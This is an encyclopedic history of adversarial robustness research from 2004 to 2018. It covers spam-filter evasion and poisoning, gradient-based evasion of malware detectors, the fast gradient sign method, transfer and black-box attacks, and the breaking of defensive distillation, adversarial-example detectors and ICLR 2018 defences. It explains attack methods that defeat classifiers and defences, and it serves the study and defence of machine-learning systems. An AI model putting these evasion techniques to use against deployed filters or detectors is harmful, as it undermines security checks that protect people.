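# Adversarial robustness research and how it changed the testing of AI systems before release

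## Adversarial examples and how they were found, 2004–2016

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. Researchers in the field build inputs that cause such failures and look for defences against them. The work began with spam filters in the early 2000s. It grew quickly after 2013, when researchers at Google and several other institutions reported that some of the best image-recognition systems of the day would misread a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. The field now also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get chatbots past their safeguards, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that an AI agent may follow. Developers of large AI models attack their own systems before release, using methods that come partly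 from this research.

Adversarial robustness research studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has deliberately altered or built to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For the field's first decade, the model was nearly always a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail, or one of many kinds of object in a photograph. A classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, and the usual test is to count its errors on examples held back from training. That test is informative as long as the inputs in real use come from the same source as the test inputs, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. Someone who picks inputs to cause errors breaks this assumption, so a classifier can do very well on the test and still be easy to beat.

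### Spam filters and the first threat models

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. The filter scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. Words more common in spam get a positive score, and words more common in legitimate mail get a negative one. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. A spammer can therefore keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words common in legitimate mail until the total falls below the threshold.

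People disagreed, partly along commercial lines, about whether Bayesian poisoning worked in practice. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, observed that companies selling other kinds of filter said it did, while people behind Bayesian filters said it did not. He worked on a Bayesian filter himself, POPFile, and had presented two attacks on it at a conference at MIT in 2004. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second also added random words, but each message carried a web bug, a remote image that showed the sender whether the message had arrived. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter to identify the words associated with success. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the filter. The second attack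 worked because the attacker could learn which words helped, but he thought it impractical, since a mail program that blocks remote images defeats it.

The same year, Wittel and Wu tested the random-word attack on two other filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took one short spam message, added between 10 and 400 dictionary words and generated 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every version, but SpamBayes passed 858 of the 1,000 longest versions as legitimate mail. When Wittel and Wu instead added words from a list of common English words, 100 were enough to get 943 of 1,000 versions through SpamBayes, while CRM114 still caught them all. The experiment used only one original message, and critics objected that the test emails had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. Even so, it shows that the attack's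 near-total failure against POPFile was weak evidence about spam filters in general.

These experiments lacked what security researchers call a threat model, which sets the conditions under which an attack counts by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave what they believed to be the first systematic treatment, modelling the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary wants malicious messages to pass as innocent and may change any feature of a message, at some cost. Against naive Bayes, the adversary's problem is arithmetic. A message's score is above the threshold by some gap, each possible change reduces the gap by a known amount at a known cost, and the adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes it. If that set costs more than a delivered message is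 worth, the adversary leaves the message alone. Dalvi and colleagues note, for example, that a spammer will not rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer sells the product. They then computed the classifier's best reply to this adversary, and in their spam experiments it did far better than an ordinary filter. They analysed only one move by each side because computing the game's full equilibrium was infeasible.

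Dalvi and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows everything about the classifier, including its learned parameters. The field now calls this a white-box attack. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that a real spammer would rarely know so much, and the following year Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption in *Adversarial Learning*. They asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and gave efficient procedures for reverse-engineering linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. Theirs was an early black-box attack, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

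*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) extended the analysis from spam filters to any learning system that might be attacked, and sorted attacks along three axes. An attack may tamper with the training data or only probe the trained system; target one particular input or any input that will do; and try to get something past the system or cause so many errors that the owner switches it off. The first distinction has lasted best, under the names poisoning (during training) and evasion (afterwards). *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that a poisoning attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, because the attacker alters the input and leaves the classifier unchanged.

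Barreno and colleagues also assumed, as "standard security practice", that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the defender uses, so security must not depend on keeping it secret. They defined loss in the standard way, as a number that is zero when the classifier's output is right and positive when it is wrong. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until the total loss on the training examples is small. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and adjust the input until the loss is large.

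### Evasion by gradient descent

By about 2010, security researchers generally knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and some hoped that nonlinear ones would hold up better. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field they helped develop, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe a case from 2013. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine, then a standard type of classifier, in a version that can draw curved boundaries between classes. They attacked their own detector with the most aggressive strategy they could think of, and it succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They could not explain this mathematically, but supposed that the detector was robust because the nonlinear transformation inside the classifier would be hard to invert.

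The supposition was wrong. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including both Šrndić and Laskov, explained how to attack such a classifier without inverting the transformation. The attacker only needs to know which small change to the input lowers the classifier's "malicious" score fastest. The gradient of the score provides this by giving, for each input feature, the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases. The attack starts from a malicious file, computes the gradient, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats. If a step carries the file further from the original than the threat model allows, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region and continues. Biggio and colleagues wrote this distance limit, called the perturbation bound, as d_max, while later papers on images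 usually use ε (epsilon).

For PDF files, the detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise these counts. The distance between the original and altered files was the total number of keywords added, and the attack had to stay within a set limit. The detectors were tested on 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with each set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector. Support vector machines with curved boundaries took somewhat more added keywords to evade.

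Neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple connected units, seemed much more robust than either, but only because the attack often stalled. Far from the boundary between classes, the network's score was nearly flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search made no progress for many files. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective that pulled the malicious file towards the region where harmless files lie, and the attack then evaded the networks far more often.

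Those results assumed that the attacker had full access. In a second setting, the attacker knew the type of classifier and the features it used but had neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collected just 100 files, had the target classifier label them, and trained a substitute on the labeled files. Files altered to fool the substitute evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files altered with full knowledge of it.

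The history of the PDF detectors illustrates the rule behind nearly all later testing of defences. A classifier is secure under a threat model only if no permitted input defeats it, so one successful attack is enough to show that it is insecure. After a failed attack, it remains possible that a better search may find an input that defeats the classifier.

Biggio and Roli conclude that evaluators should design the attack for the system they are testing. An attack designed or tuned against the particular defence under test is now called an adaptive attack. The 0.025% came from an attack that Biggio and Roli judge suitable for linear classifiers but too simple for the nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

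### Deep networks and imperceptible changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made adversarial examples famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), while trying to understand what deep neural networks learn rather than how someone might attack them. These networks, which have many layers and up to billions of connections, were overtaking other methods at recognising images and speech in 2012 and 2013, but researchers could say little about what they had learned. One of the team's methods was to take an image that a network classified correctly and search for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the search to alter the background or the structure of the objects, and so to reveal what the network relied on. Instead, the altered images looked to a human eye like the originals. One set of examples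 shows ordinary photographs, each with a near-identical partner that the network labels an ostrich.

The networks' errors evidently depended much more on the direction of a change to the image than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise that had a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large and enough to make the digits hard to read, the classifier was still right 51% of the time.

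They also found that the altered images transferred, meaning that an image built to fool one network would often fool another with a different architecture or different training data. This was harder to explain than the original finding. If adversarial examples were accidents of a particular network's wiring, there was no reason to expect two networks to share them.

Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name. Researchers first guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the networks were instead vulnerable because they were too linear and had so many input dimensions.

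A simple classifier illustrates the argument. Its score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.01. If the attacker changes every input by the full 0.01, matching the sign of its weight, each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, for a total of 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effect cancels, and the typical total is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The deliberate changes therefore have about thirty times the effect of random changes of the same size. This advantage grows with the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, fewer than a small colour photograph has, the deliberate changes shift the score by 100 and the random ones by about 0.3.

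With n inputs, weights of average size m and a bound ε on the change to each input, the deliberate shift is ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the bound stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was surprising partly because people live in three dimensions and are not used to hundreds of tiny effects adding up.

A deep network is not a weighted sum. But many networks use components that behave almost linearly, because these are easier to train, and so the same reasoning gives an attack. Write J for the loss, x for the input and η for the change to it. If the loss is close to linear near x, then

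J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that g₁ gives the rate at which the loss rises as the first pixel gets brighter. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible and may move each pixel by at most ε. Since every pixel has its own term, the choice for each one is independent of the others: raise the pixel by ε where its gradient is positive and lower it by ε where its gradient is negative. That gives

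x' = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss).

The fast gradient sign method raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, where ε is the most that any pixel may change. For a linear classifier, no other change within that limit raises the loss more. Szegedy and colleagues had needed a slow optimisation for every image, but this method needs only one gradient, which comes from the same calculation that developers run at every step of training.

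Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several models. For a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label. That is about one step in the 256 levels of an ordinary digital image. They also measured the error rates below on two smaller datasets, MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes. A maxout network is a type of deep network, and a softmax classifier is a simple, nearly linear model.

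| Model and data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow radial basis function network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 produces visible changes. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The bound in a threat model is always a judgement of this sort. It approximates "a change that should not matter", and how well it does so depends on the data.

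Later papers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker makes the most damaging change to each one that the threat model allows. The 89.4% error rate in the table leaves the maxout network with 10.6% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. Its true robust accuracy is the same or lower, because a stronger attack might make the network misclassify some of the remaining digits. Any robust accuracy measured only with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true value. The complementary figure, attack success rate, is the share of attempts that succeed.

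Because the fast gradient sign method requires little computation, it was practical to generate adversarial examples during training and train on them too, an approach called adversarial training. This reduced the maxout network's error rate under the same method from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test used the same one-step attack as the training, so the result provides little evidence about other attacks. When the trained model misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

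Besides the success of their attack, Goodfellow and colleagues supported the linear explanation by testing several rival ideas, which did badly. If adversarial examples were quirks of individual networks, averaging over many networks should have removed them, but an ensemble of twelve still had an error rate of 91.1% on adversarial examples. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped either, as the arithmetic above predicts. The radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is the least linear model in the table, was also the only one with almost no confidence in its mistakes. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as generally accepted but argued for a different one. Later work has cast more doubt on it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found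 that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of a network, with more nonlinearity along the attack direction than along a random one, and later accounts attribute adversarial examples to the data as much as to the network. The arithmetic of many small changes remains correct for linear models, but it is unclear how much of the behaviour of deep networks it explains.

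Other attacks soon followed, and they defined a small change in different ways. *DeepFool* (2015) looked for the nearest point at which the label changes and found smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method did. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues changed a few pixels instead of all of them. By altering 4.02% of the input features on average, they produced the wrong label they had chosen in 97% of attempts. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible pattern could make a network misclassify most natural photographs it was added to, and that the pattern carried over to other networks.

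### Attacks without access, and attacks on paper

In the attacks on deep networks so far, the attacker had the model's parameters, its gradient and direct control of every pixel. If attacks had needed all three, a company could have protected a model by keeping it on its own servers.

Adversarial examples built against one model can also fool another, so an attacker does not need the target model's parameters. The linear view offers one explanation for this transfer. If a change works because of its direction rather than its exact endpoint, then adversarial examples fill broad regions of space, and these regions will overlap for two models that have learned similar weights from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by building adversarial digits against a deep maxout network and showing them to two other models. Among the digits that both models in a pair got wrong, the simple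 softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. These results fit the claim that deep networks resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain every shared mistake.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned transfer into a black-box attack on deep networks. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the labels it returns and trains a substitute network on them, then improves the substitute with the labels for further, carefully chosen inputs. The attacker uses the substitute's gradient to build adversarial examples and sends them to the target, relying on transfer. This is the substitute-classifier attack of Biggio and colleagues, but the attacker starts with less knowledge. Biggio and Roli fairly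 object to calling it an attack with no knowledge, since anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training data were pictures of animals. Still, a developer who keeps the parameters secret makes an attack more laborious but does not prevent it.

The other requirement was control of the pixels. An attacker who uploads a file sets the value of every pixel, but a camera adds blur, glare and a slight change of angle, which could reasonably be expected to erase changes of one or two brightness levels. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio tested this by printing adversarial images on paper, photographing the prints with a mobile phone and giving the photographs to an image classifier. It still misclassified a large share of them, even though nobody had adjusted the images for the camera. Researchers had attacked physical sensors before.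 Biggio and Roli point to work by Matsumoto and colleagues, earlier than any of the spam research, in which fingerprint readers accepted fake fingers moulded from plastic-like materials. The 2016 experiment showed that a hardly visible perturbation designed entirely in software could still work after being printed and photographed.

### Who found them first

Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cited any of the security research on spam and malware, and for some years many people who came to the subject through deep learning did not know that it existed. A small example survives from Carnegie Mellon University, where a machine-learning reading group discussed the 2013 paper in November 2014. The presenter's slides, published later as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, wonder what adversarial examples would look like for other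 classifiers and add that someone should try a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published exactly that the year before. (The group was sharp in other ways. One member, David Choi, asked whether the effect might be generic in very high dimensions, a month before the linear argument appeared.)

Biggio and Roli call the belief that the field began in 2014 its "primary misconception". They date it to work on spam in 2004, and can cite a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2007 and an annual workshop on AI and security that had reached its tenth edition by 2017. The field's name also predates 2014. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, described an emerging field under that title. Surveys written from within deep learning instead credited Google's team. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) states that Szegedy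 and colleagues were the first to discover adversarial examples and coined the term. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) makes a narrower claim, that they were the first to show that small perturbations to images could fool deep learning models.

The careful version of the claim seems about right. The general phenomenon, the use of gradients to find evasions and the use of a substitute classifier had all been published before the Google paper, and neural networks were among the targets. But the networks in the 2013 malware study had a single hidden layer, and its only attack on images made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7 after changes that were easy to see. Biggio and Roli describe those digits as the first adversarial examples against nonlinear algorithms on that dataset, but the original paper names a linear support vector machine as the target.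 No earlier security research had shown that large networks fail on natural photographs after invisible changes, or that the same altered picture fools networks of different design. Biggio and Roli do not accuse anyone of borrowing, and describe the two lines of work as parallel discoveries from different starting points.

Biggio and Roli's more useful complaint is about the focus on small changes. Deep-learning researchers wanted to study how networks behave, so they looked for the smallest change that flips a label, and many people came to treat smallness as part of the definition of an adversarial example. A criminal with a malicious PDF has no reason to keep the change small as long as the file still works, and would rather the classifier be confident that the file is harmless than barely accept it. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend attacks that make the classifier as confident as possible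 in the wrong answer within a stated limit on the change, repeated at a series of limits. This produces a curve showing how performance falls as the attacker gets stronger. Two classifiers can change rank as the limit rises, and the one with the better ordinary test score may be the first to fail.

Interest in the subject had grown meanwhile. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures posted to the preprint server arXiv in the two years before they wrote, most of them about deep networks and computer vision.

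## The first defences and their failures, 2015–2018

Defensive distillation looked especially promising among the early defences. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it reduced the success rate of their own attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that distilled networks were about as easy to fool as ordinary ones.

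### Defensive distillation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to compress a large network into a small one. It relies on the last step of a classifier. The network computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With scores z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)],

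where T is a setting known as the temperature. Networks normally use T = 1. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the scores and so brings the probabilities closer together.

In defensive distillation, the developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The developer then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities instead of the single correct label. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 before using the second network.

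Papernot and colleagues reasoned that a network is easy to attack when small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. They argued that training on probabilities would keep the network from becoming overconfident and make its output vary more smoothly around the training images. They also showed algebraically that, for fixed scores, a higher temperature makes the gradients of the probabilities smaller. Their argument was weakest for the last step, when the temperature returns to 1. They expected the lower sensitivity to remain in the network's weights, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

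Papernot and colleagues tested distillation as a defence against the few-pixel attack from their other paper of that year. For each of 100 images, the attack tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels by changing at most 112 input values. On MNIST, it succeeded in 91% of attempts at temperature 1, 24.67% at temperature 5 and 0.45% at temperature 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation at temperature 100 reduced its success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. The gradients also almost disappeared, with an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undistilled network. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but wrote that distillation "does not start an arms race", because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit it.

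In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the gradients had vanished for a different reason. During training, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network has to make its scores about 100 times larger than usual to give the right answer with high probability. The developer then removes the division, but the scores remain large.

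If an ordinary network scores the correct class 10 points above its only rival, the rival's probability is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. A network trained at temperature 100 learns a gap of about 1,000 instead, which is divided by 100 during training to give 10 again. After training, at temperature 1, the rival's probability becomes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The 32-bit numbers used in these experiments cannot represent positive values much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to exactly zero. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the gap, so it also rounds to zero for every pixel, and the attack has no direction to move in.

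None of this makes the network harder to fool, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which one is largest. A distilled network therefore gives each image the same label at temperature 1 as at temperature 100, and has the same adversarial examples at both. Carlini and Wagner's measurements fit this explanation. The absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

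Carlini and Wagner needed only small changes to repair the attack. They divided the scores by the temperature again before computing the gradient, and made two minor changes to how the attack chose pixels. It then produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of the digits, changing 36.4 pixels on average, well within the defenders' limit of 112. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network, but they cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

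The following month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented a more general attack that works on the scores and never uses the probabilities. For a chosen wrong label, the target, it looks for an altered image x' that minimises

(distance from the original)² + c × f(x'),

where f(x') is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class. Once f falls to zero, the target has caught up with every other class. The attacker can also tell the search to continue until the target leads by a margin κ (kappa), which produces adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The constant c sets how much the search cares about the label compared with the distance, and the attack finds a good value by trying many. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the worst needed changes about three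 times as large as the best. Versions based on probabilities tended to do badly because their gradients are tiny near the original image and grow enormously on the way to the adversarial one, so no single c suits the whole search.

This attack, now usually called the Carlini–Wagner attack, found an adversarial example for every image it was tried on, with or without distillation. With random target labels, distillation raised the average distance, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but the altered images still looked like the originals. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, the correlation between temperature and distance on MNIST was −0.05, so the steady improvement that the defenders had seen came from their attack getting worse as the temperature rose. Carlini and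 Wagner also defeated distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They built high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, and these transferred to the distilled one with 100% success when the confidence margin was large enough.

Dividing the scores by the temperature should also have made the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, but the method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

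The defenders' first publication after the break, a note dated 19 July 2016 titled *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), did not address it. The note reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, cutting its success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. This result adds little, because that method takes a single step along a gradient that distillation rounds to zero. Ten months later, in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) conceded that distillation "can now be evaded" and gave two reasons: adversarial examples transfer from undefended models, and the defence had destroyed the gradients that some attacks need without reducing the model's errors, an effect known as gradient masking.

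Papernot and McDaniel proposed a new version of defensive distillation that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. This time they tested it with an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's, and checked for gradient masking by comparing direct attacks with transferred ones. Both did about equally well, as expected if the gradients were sound. The direct attack still succeeded at some settings, and they described the evaluation, which used only MNIST, as preliminary. As late as January 2018, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reported only that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against distillation.

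### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Because adversarial examples were so difficult to classify correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. The tests covered an attacker who did not know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the training method but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

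| What the detector looked for | Number of detectors | What beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences that a neural network learned from examples of normal and attacked images | 3 | Attacking the classifier and the detector as one combined network |
| Unusual use of principal components, the main directions in which images or a network's internal values vary | 3 | Changing only the leading components; for the detector on internal values, the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack |
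| Statistical differences from normal images | 2 | The ordinary attack; on MNIST, one detector also required a term in the objective that rewards resemblance to normal images |
| Labels that change when the network is randomised or the image blurred | 2 | Attacking many random versions at once; treating the blur as one more layer of the network |

The learned detectors did well on attacks like those in their training data. Two of them caught at least 98% of Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST when they had been trained on such examples and the attacker did not try to evade them. But a detector is also a classifier that an attacker can fool. Carlini and Wagner combined the image classifier and the detector into one network, with an additional class for "adversarial", and searched for images that this network put in the target class. The search always succeeded, and the average distance between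 the original and altered images on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to about 2.3. Attackers without the detector's parameters did nearly as well. When Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of one detector on separate data and attacked the copy, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original.

One of the detectors based on principal components relied on a quirk of MNIST. Normal MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero. Attacks tend to alter these pixels slightly, which shows up clearly in the last principal components. An attacker could leave the border unchanged to avoid detection. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

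Another detector measured how close an image was, in the network's last hidden layer, to training images with the same label. It worked on images of digits, where evading it increased the size of the attacker's changes to a distance of 3.81, enough for people to begin noticing them. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images were closer to training images of their new class than the originals were to those of their own.

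The most resistant detector ran the network 30 times with random units switched off (dropout) and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. It caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge of the detector largely failed, and it still caught 60% of the results. They found that their objective had the same scaling problem as the less effective objectives in their earlier paper. They replaced it with the average of the usual objective over many copies of the network, each with a fixed random set of units switched off, and fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were five times as large as before, but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most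 promising direction for future work.

Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than reported, even against an attacker who did not know they were there. Against a fully informed attacker, five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. The evidence is weaker for some detectors than for others, because seven had no public code and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. They had great trouble training one that monitored the network's internal layers. Their version caught 81% of attacks but wrongly flagged 28% of normal images, and its designers might have trained it better. The informed attack on this detector is more convincing because it evaded detection completely with changes nobody could see.

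### Nine defences at ICLR 2018

By 2018 researchers routinely tested defences against attacks that take many gradient steps, and the new defences appeared to survive them. That year the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that argued for robustness to white-box attack without a mathematical proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine defences interfered with the attacker's gradient. They called this effect obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from how a defence is built.

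| Defence | What it does | What happens to the gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | Shattered, and in some versions random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (CIFAR-10) | Detects inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
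| Stochastic activation pruning (CIFAR-10) | Switches off random units in the network | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image towards more probable images before classifying it | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Replaces the image with the nearest one an image generator can produce | Vanishing | 55% |
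| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Trains on attacked images | Usable | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Trains on attacked images, some made against an earlier network | Usable | 15% |

Not all the figures in the column are comparable, because Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the threat model from its own paper. Attacks on most of the CIFAR-10 defences could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or 8 of 256 brightness levels, but attacks on the cascade method could change it by at most 0.015. On ImageNet, the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label instead of any wrong label.

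A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some step of the defence is not smooth. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the pixel slightly usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, and at certain values a digit flips, where no gradient exists. The remedy is to run the defence unmodified when computing the network's output, but to pretend that the awkward step was a smooth one when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It is simplest for defences that clean up an image and return something similar. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

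gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step of the new attack is slightly off, but the errors mostly average out over many steps. The thermometer encoding paper had reported 50% accuracy under an attack built for its encoded inputs, and the new attack reduced this to zero. For the encoding combined with adversarial training, the paper had reported 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The paper's own results had included a warning sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another model had lowered accuracy to 67%, below the 80% measured with full access to the model, although an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it.

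Random gradients arise when the defence makes a fresh random choice each time it sees an image, so a step that helps the attacker against one choice may do nothing against the next. In a method called Expectation over Transformation, the attacker draws many random choices, computes the gradient for each and follows the average. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested only against single-step attacks. The designers of random resizing and padding had attacked a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had ruled out attacking a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the whole range of patterns and brought accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier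 was wrong ten times out of ten. This was also a setback for randomisation, which Carlini and Wagner had been hopeful about the year before.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop of calculations before classifying, because the gradient has to pass back through every step of the loop. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use such loops. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack and dismissed an attack on the complete system as too difficult and requiring too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used the smooth approximation to avoid the loop and reduced accuracy to 9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

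Athalye and colleagues had less success with Defense-GAN. In principle it offers no protection, because its generator can produce some adversarial images, and a perfect version of the defence would leave those unchanged. The team found such images by searching the generator's outputs. But the real defence finds the generator's nearest image only approximately, and this imprecision changed the adversarial images enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using the smooth approximation, succeeded 45% of the time. The team therefore counted six defences as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The two defences whose accuracy they could not reduce below the claimed level were both forms of adversarial training.

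### Disputes over the threat model

Athalye and colleagues first posted an abstract in February 2018 that described "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018" and counted seven of eight as relying on obfuscated gradients. In the published version, they counted seven of nine and included only defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This narrower scope matters because a successful attack with full access to the model does not refute a defence that claims only to resist black-box attacks.

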